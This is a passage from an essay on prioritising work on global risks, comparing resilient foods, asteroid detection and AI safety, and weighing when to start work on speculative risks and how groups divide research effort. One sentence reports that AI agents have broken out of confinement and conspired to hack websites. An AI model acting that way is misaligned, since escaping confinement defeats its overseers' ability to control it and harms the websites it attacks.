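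The paper gives two versions of its estimate, one based on a survey of people who study global catastrophes and the other on figures from Anders Sandberg, one of the paper's authors. On average, the people surveyed thought a full-scale nuclear war would destroy 42% of humanity's long-term potential, while Sandberg's average was 7%. In the survey version, preparing resilient foods a year sooner would raise the long-term value of humanity by an average of 0.2%. In Sandberg's version, the average gain was 0.008%, or 25 times smaller.

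The AI side of the model used an expected total of 500 safety researchers by the time anyone built a dangerous system. If 500 more would avert 3% of the bad outcomes, each would avert 0.006% on average, and with logarithmic returns the first of them would avert about 1.4 times that. The model's other assumptions were that each person who joined would raise the eventual total by 2.3 people and that a career cost $6 million. With a risk from AI of about 5%, roughly the model's average, funding one career would cut the total risk by about 1 in 100,000.

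Denkenberger and colleagues assumed logarithmic returns for food too. People had spent less than $1 million directly on resilient foods, while the model included an expected $3 billion for AI safety. That gap explains most of the result. The next dollar for food did 400 times as much good as the next dollar for AI safety in the survey version, and 100 times as much in Sandberg's. For the hundred-millionth dollar, food did about 6 times as much good in the survey version and 3 or 4 times as much in Sandberg's. The researchers were 98–99% confident that food was better for the next dollar and 84–93% confident for the hundred-millionth.

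They tested the result by setting inputs to the values least favourable to food. AI safety came out ahead only after three such changes in the survey version and five in Sandberg's.

This estimate is dated. McAleese counted about 1,100 people in AI safety in 2025, more than twice the model's projection, and philanthropists will have given the field about $2.4 billion in 2025 and 2026. Under the model's assumptions, the extra people and money make another dollar for AI safety less valuable. But many people now expect powerful AI much sooner. An earlier arrival would shorten the time in which resilient foods could be useful and might raise the risk that AI safety work is meant to reduce.

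The survey is also weak evidence. Only eight of the 32 people invited replied. Four had ties to ALLFED, the charity that ran the survey and works on resilient foods, and two had co-written the paper. *Unjournal's 1st eval is up* (david_reinstein, 2023) quotes three experts who reviewed the paper. One of them, Alex Bates, thought it important but said it would be premature to move money from AI to food based on it. He wanted evidence that spending $86 million would be better than doing nothing, since companies might develop some of these foods anyway. A comment on *Introducing Impact List*, a post about ranking philanthropists, says outside analyses rate resilient foods and AI safety as closer to equal.

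Even if the result is right and work on food needs money urgently, society shouldn't necessarily spend more on it in total than on AI. In *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues built a similar model of preparations for a worldwide loss of electricity. They found that the next dollar would do more good there than in AI safety, but concluded that AI safety was more important and should receive more money in total.

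Denkenberger and colleagues thought that work on asteroid impacts was much less cost-effective than resilient foods, but they didn't model it. They estimated that a dollar spent on AI safety raised humanity's long-term potential by between 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻¹¹, while Newberry estimated that a dollar spent on finding the last giant asteroids lowers the chance of extinction by about 3 × 10⁻²¹. On these figures, AI safety work is at least several million times more cost-effective. The two estimates measure slightly different things, and astronomers do more than look for giant asteroids, but only a very large correction would close the gap.

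### Should anyone trust these numbers?

The result *R* = 1,000 looks far more exact than the guesses behind it, but only its rough size matters. The computer scientist in the illustration needs to know only whether the AI risk is above or below about 1 in 10,000, and most people who have thought about the subject can answer that. Choosing without numbers requires the same guesses but makes them harder for others to see and correct.

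That reply works for errors in the inputs, because readers can replace the probabilities with their own, but not for a model that leaves something out. Anca Hanea, another reviewer david_reinstein quotes, complained that the food paper did not test whether a differently built model would give a different answer. The paper's model treats a nuclear war and an AI catastrophe as if neither could affect the other, although Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that a war could stop anyone from ever building advanced AI.

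*Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective* discusses a way to compare risks without estimating their probabilities. Suppose governments have divided their spending so that another dollar would save the same number of lives in the near future whichever risk it went to. Risks then differ only in how much of the long-term future is lost for each life lost now, so two dangers that could both cause extinction come out equal. This method avoids invented figures, but it assumes that governments have weighed asteroids against superintelligence correctly. That is hard to believe, given NASA's difficulty in staffing its planetary defence office and the small part that governments played in AI safety until recently.

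Another objection is that AI safety work may do harm, for instance by helping a company build more powerful systems. If a year of work has a 60% chance of lowering the risk and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected benefit is a fifth of what it would be if the work could only help. In the illustration, that reduces *R* from 1,000 to 200, and AI is still the better choice. But if harm is more likely than benefit, *R* is negative, and the size of the AI risk becomes a reason not to work on it.

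Denkenberger and colleagues replied that both food and AI work could backfire and that neither seemed obviously more likely to. They allowed that a plan to feed survivors might make governments less afraid of nuclear war, and in the survey version they reduced the value of preparing for one by an average of 4%. The reply is less convincing for asteroids, because a telescope is much less likely to make an impact worse than a researcher at an AI company is to speed up a dangerous product. People who worry about this can still choose AI work unlikely to make systems more powerful, such as testing them for dangerous abilities.

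Work can also do harm even when it lowers the risk. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a strong world government that would cut the chance of extinction by terrorism from 1% to zero, but would make the whole future 5% less valuable by locking in authoritarian rule. Forming this government would do more harm than good. Some ways of controlling AI might do similar harm if they left a few people with permanent power over everyone else. The formula for *R* counts only the change in probability, so anyone using it has to subtract such harm separately.

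Finally, people may feel that a small but well-supported estimate should count for more than a large but disputed one. Astronomers can support the rate of impacts with evidence from craters and surveys, whereas Ord's 10% is one philosopher's judgement. It is reasonable to discount a disputed figure, but dividing Ord's by a hundred still gives an *R* of 10. The astronomer would need a reason to divide it by more than 400.

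The asteroid estimate is also less solid than it looks, because there is much less evidence about whether an impact would end humanity, or how much another year of work would help, than about how often large objects hit the Earth. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that the search for giant asteroids would save, on average, about 300,000 future lives for each $100. The figure is so high because they multiply a 1 in 300 billion reduction in risk by an expected 10²⁴ future people. Anyone who distrusts arguments that rest on tiny probabilities and enormous benefits has more reason to distrust this one than an argument about a risk of 1 in 10, or even 1 in 1,000.

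## Should one wait until a speculative risk is better understood?

In 2008 nobody could have estimated *R* with any confidence, because nobody knew how likely a catastrophe from AI was. Someone in that position can start work on the risk anyway, or work on something else until people understand it better. Aaronson worked on something else, mainly because he thought that easier questions had to come first.

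### Easier questions first

In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson compared building a human-level AI to settling P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. He didn't spend his life on either, even though P versus NP is the most famous question in his field. When nobody knew how to attack a problem, he had learned to look for an easier one that somebody would probably have to solve first.

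This is sensible advice about what to work on, but it doesn't tell anyone to wait. A theorist who follows it works on a smaller problem that could lead towards solving P versus NP. Aaronson later applied the same approach to AI. In a 2023 interview with the AI researcher Daniel Filan, he said that anyone who can't stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb has little hope of controlling a superintelligence, so chatbots are a good place to start. No such chatbot existed in 2008, so the advice supports waiting only if researchers then had no other smaller problem they could work on that would help make AI safe.

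Aaronson gave Filan a reason for waiting. He argued that scientists need either a clear mathematical theory or data, because they need something outside themselves that can show them they are wrong. Quantum computing had a theory for decades before it had interesting experiments. Deep learning, the method behind today's AI, has had plenty of data and almost no theory. AI safety research had neither for decades, and he thinks progress is almost impossible without at least one of them.

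This is a better argument for waiting than the one in Aaronson's post. It would hold even if superintelligence were close, because it depends only on the claim that nobody could have told good work from bad. But waiting doesn't produce a theory. The data came from companies building AI systems, which they would have done whether or not anyone cared about safety, while a theory of how to make such systems safe had to come from people who worked on it. Aaronson's advice to a field with neither theory nor data is to break off small pieces that someone can study mathematically, as string theorists have done in physics.

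### Nobody knew how far off it was

Aaronson guessed that AI was centuries or millennia away, which made waiting look safe. Yudkowsky replied that people are bad at such guesses. He wrote that flight and atomic energy looked either impossible or fifty years off when they were a century away, and still looked that way five years before they arrived. AI would feel very hard to anyone who didn't know how to build it, so that feeling was weak evidence of when it would arrive.

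Aaronson disputed the history. He thought physicists in the 1930s had quickly seen that a bomb was feasible, if only by turning a whole country into a uranium factory. Vassar, citing a biography of the physicist Leo Szilard, answered that as late as 1939, six years before the first bomb, most physicists believed a nuclear chain reaction was impossible.

Both of Yudkowsky's examples are inventions that worked, though, and experts have also expected success too soon. Another commenter quoted the foreword of a computer vision textbook. In the 1960s, leading AI researchers thought making a computer see was about as hard as a student's summer project, and forty years later nobody had managed it.

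If experts misjudge in both directions, a sensible person spreads their probability over a wide range of dates, as Cotton-Barratt does for problems of unknown difficulty. Suppose someone in 2008 thought human-level AI would take between 10 and 10,000 years, with the same probability in each factor of ten. Their median would be about 300 years, which fits Aaronson's guess, but they would still see about a one in ten chance of it arriving within 20 years. To bring that chance close to zero, they would need a reason to rule out arrival within, say, 50 years, and Yudkowsky denied that anyone had one.

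Aaronson's reason was that AI, in his view, was more like cancer or climate change, a problem with a million little keys, whereas Yudkowsky had written of "AI's key", as if one discovery might be enough. Each little key would open a door with more locked doors behind it, so progress would be slow and people could see it coming. Nesov answered that if there was a single key, and someone found it within five years, people would be less prepared than they could have been.

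Aaronson's picture was reasonable, but it poorly predicted how fast AI would advance. He told Filan that as a graduate student in 2000 he already knew the main ideas behind the deep learning revolution, including neural networks and the usual method of training them. Nobody had yet tried them on a large enough scale. Many smaller advances came later, but some of the most important ideas were already known when he wrote his post.

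### What to do early and what to leave until later

Someone who accepts that a risk might be imminent or decades away still has to decide what kind of work to do first. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) gives one reason to delay and several to start at once.

Ord calls the reason to delay nearsightedness. People see distant dangers less clearly than close ones, so they are more likely to prepare for the wrong thing. He imagines a researcher who spends ten years on ways to make a self-improving AI safer. She may then find that another risk mattered more, that a different part of the AI problem was the critical one, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. In any of these cases she could have achieved more by waiting, even though her original choice was not foolish.

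Some kinds of work lose little or nothing by starting early. The sooner someone corrects a movement that is heading in the wrong direction, the more effort they save. People who train early have more years to use their training. An hour spent persuading others to join could produce a hundred hours of their work later, although Ord warns that a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse. Money, political influence and willing people are also safe to build up early, because a movement can use them on whatever the problem turns out to be.

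Ord was less sure about a further reason to start early, which he called serial depth. Some projects consist of steps that must be done in order, as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. Hiring more people at the end can't make up for a late start. But the examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most, so he couldn't say how many decades ahead research on a risk needed to begin.

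He thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. The first guess makes a strong case for delay, because if waiting makes research ten times as useful, it is better to wait unless there is more than a 90% chance that the research will come too late.

Ord allowed some exceptions. A few people may need to do specific research early to find out whether a risk is credible, or to make it respectable enough in academia that others work on it. People also join a field because somebody is doing interesting work in it, so a movement that put off all its research would have trouble growing.

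His essay answers the question Aaronson kept asking, of what anyone could do about a superintelligence so far in advance. In 2008 a young professor with a popular blog could have helped recruit people and make the subject respectable, even if he couldn't have proved anything useful about it.

Nearsightedness is much less of a problem with asteroids, because astronomers know what they are looking for and what kind of telescope would find it. At Ord's estimate of one in a million per century, ten years of exposure to asteroids and comets carries about a one in ten million chance of an existential catastrophe. A government that delayed a survey for a decade to build a better telescope would therefore add very little to the risk of extinction, though it would leave people exposed to smaller impacts.

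### Early AI or late AI?

A reader of Aaronson's blog compared worrying about superintelligence to imagining that an asteroid will hit the Earth in a hundred years, while assuming that nobody will get better at deflecting asteroids. The comparison is a good argument for waiting if the date of impact is known, because engineers can work out how long a deflection takes and therefore when to start. They can't do this for superintelligence because nobody knows when it will arrive.

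In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) built two simple models for this case. He compared safety work that would help if human-level AI came by 2035 with work that would help if it came in the 50 years after that. Early arrival seemed much less likely. But if AI did come early, fewer people would have had time to work on its safety, so each of them would have made more difference.

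The first model assumes that one person's work doesn't change how much anyone else does. With logarithmic returns, an extra unit of work is worth less in proportion to the total work people will have done by the time they need a solution. The value of work for early AI, compared with work for late AI, is then

(chance of early AI ÷ chance of late AI) × (relevance to early AI ÷ relevance to late AI) × (total work by late AI ÷ total work by early AI).

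Relevance here means how well aimed today's work is likely to be, given how nearsighted people are. The second model assumes that work attracts more work, so a 1% increase in the total done so far keeps the total 1% higher than it would have been, however long the field keeps growing. The value of an extra unit of work then depends on its size relative to the work already done, so a single ratio, past work on late AI divided by past work on early AI, replaces the second and third ratios.

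Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute for their estimates.

| Input | Number of estimates | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of early AI ÷ chance of late AI | 8 | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance to early AI ÷ relevance to late AI | 5 | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by late AI ÷ total work by early AI | 5 | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| Past work on late AI ÷ past work on early AI | 5 | 1 to 10 | 3 |

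In the first model, multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work for early AI is about three times as valuable as work for late AI. In the second, it gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work for late AI is about 1.5 times as valuable as work for early AI. Cotton-Barratt designed the models to err in opposite directions and expected the true ratio to fall between their results.

The first input, a ratio of 0.22, means that if AI arrives within the 70 years, there is an 18% chance that it arrives in the first 20. With the other medians unchanged, preparing for early AI does more good in the first model if that chance is above about 6%, and in the second if it is above 25%. A person could therefore think late AI much more likely and still do more good by preparing for early AI.

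The inputs come from very few people, who all worked at one institute devoted to such risks. Eight of them answered the first question after discussing it together, so their answers weren't independent. Five people answered the other questions without discussion. The first model gives 0.12 if every input takes its lowest value and 153 if every input takes its highest. Those figures combine different people's extremes, so perhaps nobody believed either, but Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion.

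The result also depends on assuming logarithmic returns. If the value of extra work is instead inversely proportional to the square root of the total work, as it may be in young fields, the third input falls from 10 to about 3.2. The first model then gives 1.04, and the advantage of early AI disappears.

Uncertainty about the third input has the opposite effect. Suppose the total work done by the time AI arrives is equally likely to be 10 researcher-years or 1,000. The expected value of an extra year is then the average of *k*/10 and *k*/1,000, or about *k*/20, and most of it comes from the possibility that hardly anyone else will join. This is about 25 times the estimate of *k*/505 obtained by using the average amount of work, 505 researcher-years.

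These models help more with identifying what a person has to estimate than with deciding whether to wait. But they make it hard to defend ignoring the possibility of AI arriving early merely because a late arrival seemed more likely, which is close to what most people did.

### How the forecasts have aged

Ord's advice rested on a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate was a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. The leading researchers among them said 2050. That left at least 25 years to recruit people and choose a direction.

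In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) now gives 2038 as his median date for AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours. The two dates don't describe quite the same thing, but they are close, and the time left has fallen from 26 years to 12. By the reasoning of his earlier essay, people should by now have shifted much of their effort from building the field to specific research.

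Ord gives an 80% chance that AI capable of transforming the world will arrive between 3 and 100 years from now, so he hasn't given up on slow projects. A book, for example, takes about five years to have much effect. He thinks there is a one in five chance that AI will transform the world before then, which lowers the book's expected value by only a fifth.

The early period in Cotton-Barratt's models has about nine years left, and few people would still put the chance of AI arriving in that period at only 18%. If someone now thinks AI is as likely to arrive before 2035 as in the 50 years after, the first input, which is the ratio of those two probabilities, rises from 0.22 to 1. With the other medians unchanged, the models give 15 and 3, and both results favour work for early AI.

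The other medians have surely changed too. Many more people now work on the assumption that AI will come soon, and Ord suspects that specialists may be betting too heavily on it. If they have already done more work on early AI than on late AI, the last ratio is below 1, and the second model again favours late AI. In an August 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord accepted that work for early AI is more concrete and more neglected, but still recommended a mixture.

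Neither forecast supports doing nothing until the date becomes clear. A summary of the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists as a common mistake treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. The date will probably remain uncertain until AI has changed the world, and by then most of the slow projects will be useless.

### Can early preparation do harm?

In 2008, Aaronson asked how anyone could know that preparing for the Singularity wouldn't do more harm than good. His *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) recommends the book of the same name by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and says he wishes he had taken the danger seriously sooner. But he also told a commenter that one could argue Yudkowsky's warnings had done the kind of harm he had asked about, by helping to bring the danger closer. The warnings drew the attention of people such as Elon Musk and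 the founders of Google to powerful AI, and that attention played a direct part in the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI.

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus similarly argues that people who warned of imminent superintelligence gave AI companies free publicity and convinced the White House that the technology was vital to the nation. Marcus also thought their forecasts were far too early. Events in 2026 have made that view of the forecasts much harder to believe, but the warnings could have sped up AI development whether or not they were accurate.

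Nobody can know how AI would have developed without the warnings. Faster chips and the growth of the internet would have attracted other investors eventually, so the warnings may have changed who built these systems more than when they arrived. The objection is still a problem for Ord's advice, because the harm would have come from the kind of early work he favoured. Recruiting people and winning attention help a small field grow, but they also spread word of a powerful technology to people who want to build it. A mathematician working quietly on a narrow safety problem would have been much less likely to cause this harm, but would also have attracted fewer people to the field.

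The possibility of harm is thus a reason to be careful about publicity. It supports delaying technical research only if that research would help someone build more powerful AI.

### Aaronson changes his mind

In *OpenAI!*, Aaronson announced in June 2022 that he was taking a year's leave from the University of Texas to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Readers of his blog had asked what it would take to get him to work on the subject. He had replied that he would need a technical question he might be able to answer, and that he had a terrible record of working on things just because he felt he should. Jan Leike, who worked on safety at OpenAI, saw the exchange and asked Aaronson whether he was serious.

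Aaronson gave two reasons for his new optimism. Researchers could now test their ideas on real systems, such as the language model GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, which produces pictures from descriptions. People such as Paul Christiano had also laid the foundations of a mathematical theory. Christiano, a former student of Aaronson's at MIT, took a doctorate in quantum computing before moving to AI safety full time. He had applied ideas from complexity theory to AI safety, for example in a scheme where AI systems debate each other so that a less capable judge can find the right answer.

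Some critics said Aaronson had waited until the subject was respectable. He agreed, but defended the delay on principle. He could think of almost no research programme that had succeeded over decades against the opposition of mainstream scientists. So the best time to enter a fringe subject is arguably when one can foresee how it will become mainstream, and not before. He had entered quantum computing that way as a teenager in the 1990s, and he thought many physicists had done the same with chain reactions in the 1930s. If he had tried to be right about AI sooner, he might have had to take many dubious worries seriously as well. He admitted that this defence might be self-serving.

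The rule saves time, because most fringe subjects never become important and someone who investigated them all would get little else done. It also suits scientists who know they work badly on questions that don't interest them.

Waiting until a risk is better understood can leave very little time to work on it. If Vassar was right about the physicists of 1939, those who waited for their colleagues to take chain reactions seriously had only six years before the first bomb. Waiting also depends on someone else starting earlier. Christiano, Aaronson's former student, moved to AI safety about a decade ago, well before GPT-3, and helped create part of the research path that Aaronson could see in 2022.

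Yudkowsky had meanwhile come to think that humanity was almost certainly doomed. Aaronson observed that the two of them had nearly changed places. Yudkowsky had once urged everyone to work on the problem but now saw hardly any promising research, while Aaronson, who had kept his distance, thought the field was becoming interesting.

By September 2026 Aaronson had gone further, conceding in a post that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes. He recalled that twenty years earlier, sceptical computer scientists used to say they would start to worry when AI agents broke out of confinement and conspired to hack websites, or when AI solved one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical questions. Both had now happened. He wrote that he would ask himself every day why he had been wrong, and he urged other mathematicians to consider working on alignment.

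### A bad outcome or a bad decision?

Aaronson's concession shows who made the better prediction, but not whether he was wrong to stay in quantum computing. A bet at even odds that a die won't land on six is a good one, even if the die then lands on six. Similarly, Cotton-Barratt points out that if there is a 1% chance that AI will come soon, preparing for it may be well worthwhile, even though 99 times out of 100 the people who prepare will look as though they wasted their time.

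The fair test is what a person could have known in 2008. Nobody then had good grounds for confidence that AI would be this powerful by now, and Aaronson notes that even Yudkowsky didn't foresee the models of 2022. But some readers of *The Singularity Is Far* argued sensibly for earlier dates. William Newman cited an estimate of the brain's computing power which implied that comparable hardware would be fairly affordable within about ten years. In his experience, designers seldom took more than another decade to make use of new hardware, which suggested a date of roughly 2028. This rule of thumb could easily have failed, but it was a reason to give the early dates some weight.

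Aaronson partly acknowledged the possibility. After Vassar objected to his guess of centuries or millennia, Aaronson added that there might be "black swans along the way", a phrase he had cut from his first draft to avoid confusing people. But the possibility then played no visible part in his decision, and that was a mistake even given what he could have known in 2008.

Whether Aaronson was right to wait depends on what one more theorist could have done. Cotton-Barratt's two models give very different answers. In the first, a year of research adds equally to the total work done before superintelligence arrives, whether it was done in 2008 or 2025. Work in 2008 was probably less well aimed, so under this model Aaronson was right to wait. In the second, early work keeps attracting more work, so a year of research in 2008, when the field was tiny, was worth perhaps sixty times as much as one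 in 2025.

The choice between the models depends on whether Aaronson would have brought other people with him. He had students, readers and a growing reputation, so he probably would have brought a few. But a field with no way to tell good work from bad might have lost them again.

It is also hard to say whether Aaronson could have done useful research himself. In 2025 a commenter told him that nobody had achieved anything significant on alignment despite a ten-year head start, because most of the useful work needs an AI to study. Aaronson agreed that, even with hindsight, he stood by his old question about what exactly people wanted him to do. His reply is hard to reconcile with his having credited Christiano three years earlier with laying foundations.

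The projects he considered when he joined OpenAI don't fit the commenter's claim very well either. One was a theory of how to learn in surroundings where a single wrong move could kill the learner. Another was how a weak agent can check the work of a stronger one. Neither needs a modern language model, so a theorist could have taken up either question in 2008. Complexity theorists had been studying how a weak verifier can question a powerful prover since the 1980s. But at OpenAI he did work on watermarking, which lets people tell that a language model wrote a text, and nobody had any use for that in 2008.

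On balance, Aaronson's choice to stay in quantum computing in 2008 looks defensible, though he seems to have been too confident that superintelligence was far off. His decision to remain there in the following years is harder to defend. He says the first signs came about a decade ago with AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. Christiano moved into AI safety at around the same time. Aaronson followed in 2022, after his readers pressed him and OpenAI wrote to him.

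In 2008 he promised to watch for signs of danger, but he didn't say which signs would count. The sceptics he remembers did name signs, but these would come far too late to be useful. If research on a danger takes ten years, people who wait for a sign that comes two years before the danger will start eight years too late.

Astronomers have handled this better by setting the threshold for warning governments in advance, so nobody had to argue about whether asteroid 2024 YR4 was alarming enough. Someone who puts off work on a speculative risk could likewise write down which results would change their mind, choose ones that would leave enough time to act, and check for them every year or two. Each check would have taken Aaronson perhaps a week away from quantum computing.

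## What happens if everyone assumes that others are doing the work?

Aaronson could wait until 2022 to work on the risk from superintelligence partly because Christiano and others had started earlier. In 2008 he left it to a few clever people who were already thinking about it. If they had reasoned as he did, each might have left it to the others, and nobody would have thought about it.

### When one volunteer is enough

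*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) studies the simplest case, in which only one person has to act. During a power cut, for example, somebody on the street has to phone the electricity company. The call takes time and trouble, valued at *c*, and getting the power back is worth *b* to each of the *n* households. Everyone would rather phone than sit in the dark, but would prefer a neighbour to do it.

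If the neighbours can't see what the others are doing and all reason alike, each has the same chance *q* of not phoning:

1. A household that phones gains *b* − *c* for certain.
2. A household that doesn't phone gains *b* unless the other *n* − 1 households also fail to phone. On average it gains *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)).
3. In equilibrium nobody can do better by changing their mind, so the two amounts must be equal. That makes *q*^(*n*−1) equal to *c*/*b*.
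4. The chance that nobody phones is *q*^*n*, which is (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

The table shows the results when the benefit to each household is ten times the cost of the call.

| Households | Chance that each one phones | Chance that nobody phones |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 10 | 23% | 8% |
| 100 | 2% | 10% |

A larger group is more likely to fail because each person relies more on the others. It also wastes effort, since with ten households there is a 70% chance that two or more will phone. On average each household gains only *b* − *c*, which it could have had by making the call itself.

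Diekmann (1993) points out that there are also *n* equilibria in which only one person acts. That person still gains *b* − *c* and everybody else gains *b*, so nobody is worse off. But people usually can't settle on one of these equilibria without some way to coordinate.

*An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that people in a laboratory test volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But experiments have generally not supported its prediction that larger groups are more likely to end up with no volunteer. *Let George Do It* also notes that large groups that have overcome the problem are not hard to find. The theory therefore seems to overstate the problem for small favours, though a laboratory game is weak evidence about how people choose a career.

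Research on a risk also differs from a phone call because one researcher rarely finishes the job. A second usually adds something, so people have to work out how many researchers are needed as well as who they should be. Someone who wants to do good counts the benefit to everyone, which for an existential risk is enormous compared with the cost. If the benefit is 1,000 times the cost instead of ten times, the chance that none of ten people acts falls to about 1 in 2,000.

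Someone who values a solution that highly should leave it to others only if they are at least 99.9% sure that someone else will provide it. People who want to do good are therefore more likely to fail by being too confident that someone else is handling the problem than by being selfish.

### How should a group divide itself?

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) asked how scientists should divide themselves among methods when more than one is useful. In his example, a group of chemists wants to find the structure of a molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models. They all choose crystallography because they agree it is more likely to work. As a result, they never find the structure if guessing and building models was the only method that could have revealed it.

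In one version of Kitcher's model, *n* people using a method have a chance *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)) of success. Here *p* is the chance of success with unlimited effort, and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. To keep the algebra simple, he assumes that the two methods can't both work. The best number of people to put on the first method is then

(*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*,

where *N* is the size of the group. With 20 chemists, a *k* of 0.1, and a *p* of 0.5 for crystallography and 0.3 for guessing, the formula gives 12.6. The best split in whole people is 13 and 7.

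| How the chemists choose | Crystallography | Guessing | Chance of finding the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the more promising method | 20 | 0 | 43.2% |
| Everyone tries to win a prize | 16 | 4 | 49.8% |
| Best split | 13 | 7 | 51.5% |

Telling the chemists how many people use each method won't necessarily help. Suppose they have reached the best split, and a newcomer wants to be on the team that finds the answer. The newcomer's chance would be 38% as the fourteenth person on crystallography but only 17% as the eighth on guessing, so crystallography looks better. The seven who are already guessing can make the same calculation and switch to crystallography.

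A chemist who instead asks what one more person would add to each method will switch to guessing if all 20 are using crystallography. The last crystallographer adds only 0.7 percentage points to the group's chance of success, while the first person to try guessing would add 2.9. If people switch one at a time and repeat the calculation after each move, they stop with 13 using crystallography and 7 guessing. So thinking about marginal value works as long as people know how many are using each method and don't all switch at once.

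Kitcher doubted that real scientists are so altruistic, but he found that ambition can also spread them across methods. Suppose whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be that person. If all 20 chemists use crystallography, each has a 2.2% chance of the prize, while the first to switch to guessing would have a 2.9% chance. Chemists keep switching until four have moved, which gives the group most of the benefit of the best split.

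*The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) uses a similar argument to explain why scientists give the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. A newcomer to a crowded project has little chance of being first and may do better elsewhere. Strevens argues that this custom distributes scientists across projects especially well when a second success would add little, as is usual in science. *Herding and the quest for credit* (Strevens, 2013) examines ways the custom might fail.

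If Hanson was right that academics thought superintelligence a silly subject, a scientist who wanted recognition in 2008 had no reason to work on it, even with few rivals. Funders could try to offset this with generous prizes. In *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit*, Kleinberg and Oren use a model to show that a research community can produce more when some questions earn more credit than they seem to deserve.

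Ambitious people can also get stuck. In another version of Kitcher's model, a method makes little progress until enough people are using it. Suppose each method needs 20 people to reach its full potential, and 100 chemists are all using crystallography. Each has a 0.5% chance of the prize. Anyone who left alone to try guessing would have a 0.2% chance, so nobody leaves, even though three who left together would each have a 0.6% chance. Kitcher suggested that the head of a laboratory could solve this by moving the whole staff to the other method. A chemist who cared only about finding the structure would leave even if nobody else did, because crystallography has 80 more people than it can use.

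These results show what could happen in a field, but they aren't measurements of real science. Kitcher assumes that prize-seekers know how many people are using each method and how likely each method is to succeed, which real scientists seldom know. The philosopher Ryan Muldoon and a colleague found that slightly weakening two key assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models leads to quite different behaviour, according to *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a web page about their project. Ambition alone may therefore fail to fill the gaps in a field.

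### Sensible people, foolish groups

The chemists who all chose crystallography each made a reasonable choice, but together they did badly. In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011) studied how much better or worse a group can reason than its members. In their model, each scientist repeatedly chooses among several actions, such as treatments for a patient, and sees the results of their own choices and those of their closest colleagues. They proved that, by some standards of good reasoning, a method that works for a scientist alone can fail in a group, and vice versa.

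To see how the reverse could happen, imagine a doctor who always prescribes the drug with the best results she has seen so far. Working alone, she may settle on a mediocre drug and never try another. In a group whose members start with different drugs and share their results, the same rule works much better, because between them they have tried all the drugs.

Mayo-Wilson and colleagues conclude that advice that is good for one scientist may not be good for a community. But Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, are sceptical of claims that some real groups reason well even though their members reason badly. They argue that a well-known example is better explained as cooperation. If they are right, a community can't count on its members' mistakes to cancel out. The other half of the independence thesis, that sensible people can form a foolish group, matters more for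 anyone deciding whether to leave a risk to others.

### Single-player thinking

Career advice can lead people to make this mistake. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* uses the term "single-player" thinking for choosing the best action on the assumption that nobody else will react to it. That assumption is often fine, for example when other donors give for sentimental reasons and won't change their minds. But it fails in a community whose members share a goal and adjust to one another.

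Todd (2017), in *How Can We Best Work Together As a Community?*, gives the example of Amy, who is considering a job at a charity. She hears that Bob will take it if she doesn't, so she concludes that she would add very little. But if Amy takes the job, Bob is free to do something else. Suppose Amy would do 10 units of good in the job and Bob would do 9, and that Amy could instead earn money and donate it, which would do 5. By single-player reasoning, the job adds only 1 unit and donating adds 5. But if Bob would otherwise fill a second job, worth 8 units, that nobody else would take, the totals are:

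- Amy takes the job and Bob takes the second one: 10 + 8 = 18
- Amy donates and Bob takes her job: 5 + 9 = 14

Todd had seen cases where someone turned down a job because they thought they were replaceable, and the organisation then had to pull another person out of a similarly important role. He apologised for 80,000 Hours' part in spreading the idea. Amy may also be wrong that Bob is available, because many charities Todd spoke to had been trying to fill jobs for some time. If Bob is available but would otherwise do nothing useful, the simple calculation is roughly right.

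Donors are in a situation closer to the volunteer's dilemma. A donor who waits may find that someone else has paid for a charity's project, and can still pay later if nobody has. But if every donor waits, the charity's leaders spend months raising money that several people were willing to give.

Single-player thinking can also lead people to spend too much. *Doing good together* describes a case in which one group's research and another group's publicity together raise $10, though neither could have raised anything alone. Each group spends $6 and can truthfully say that the $10 depended on it. A donor who judged them separately would fund both and lose $2. The same could happen with a telescope that finds an asteroid and a spacecraft that deflects it, since neither prevents an impact without the other. 80,000 Hours proposes comparing the joint benefit with the joint cost before funding either.

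### When everyone goes to the empty field

People who take neglect seriously can make the opposite mistake. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that the three-factor formula is a poor guide for a whole research community, for grantmakers, and for researchers whom many others follow. If everyone abandoned the problems that already get attention, those problems would become neglected.

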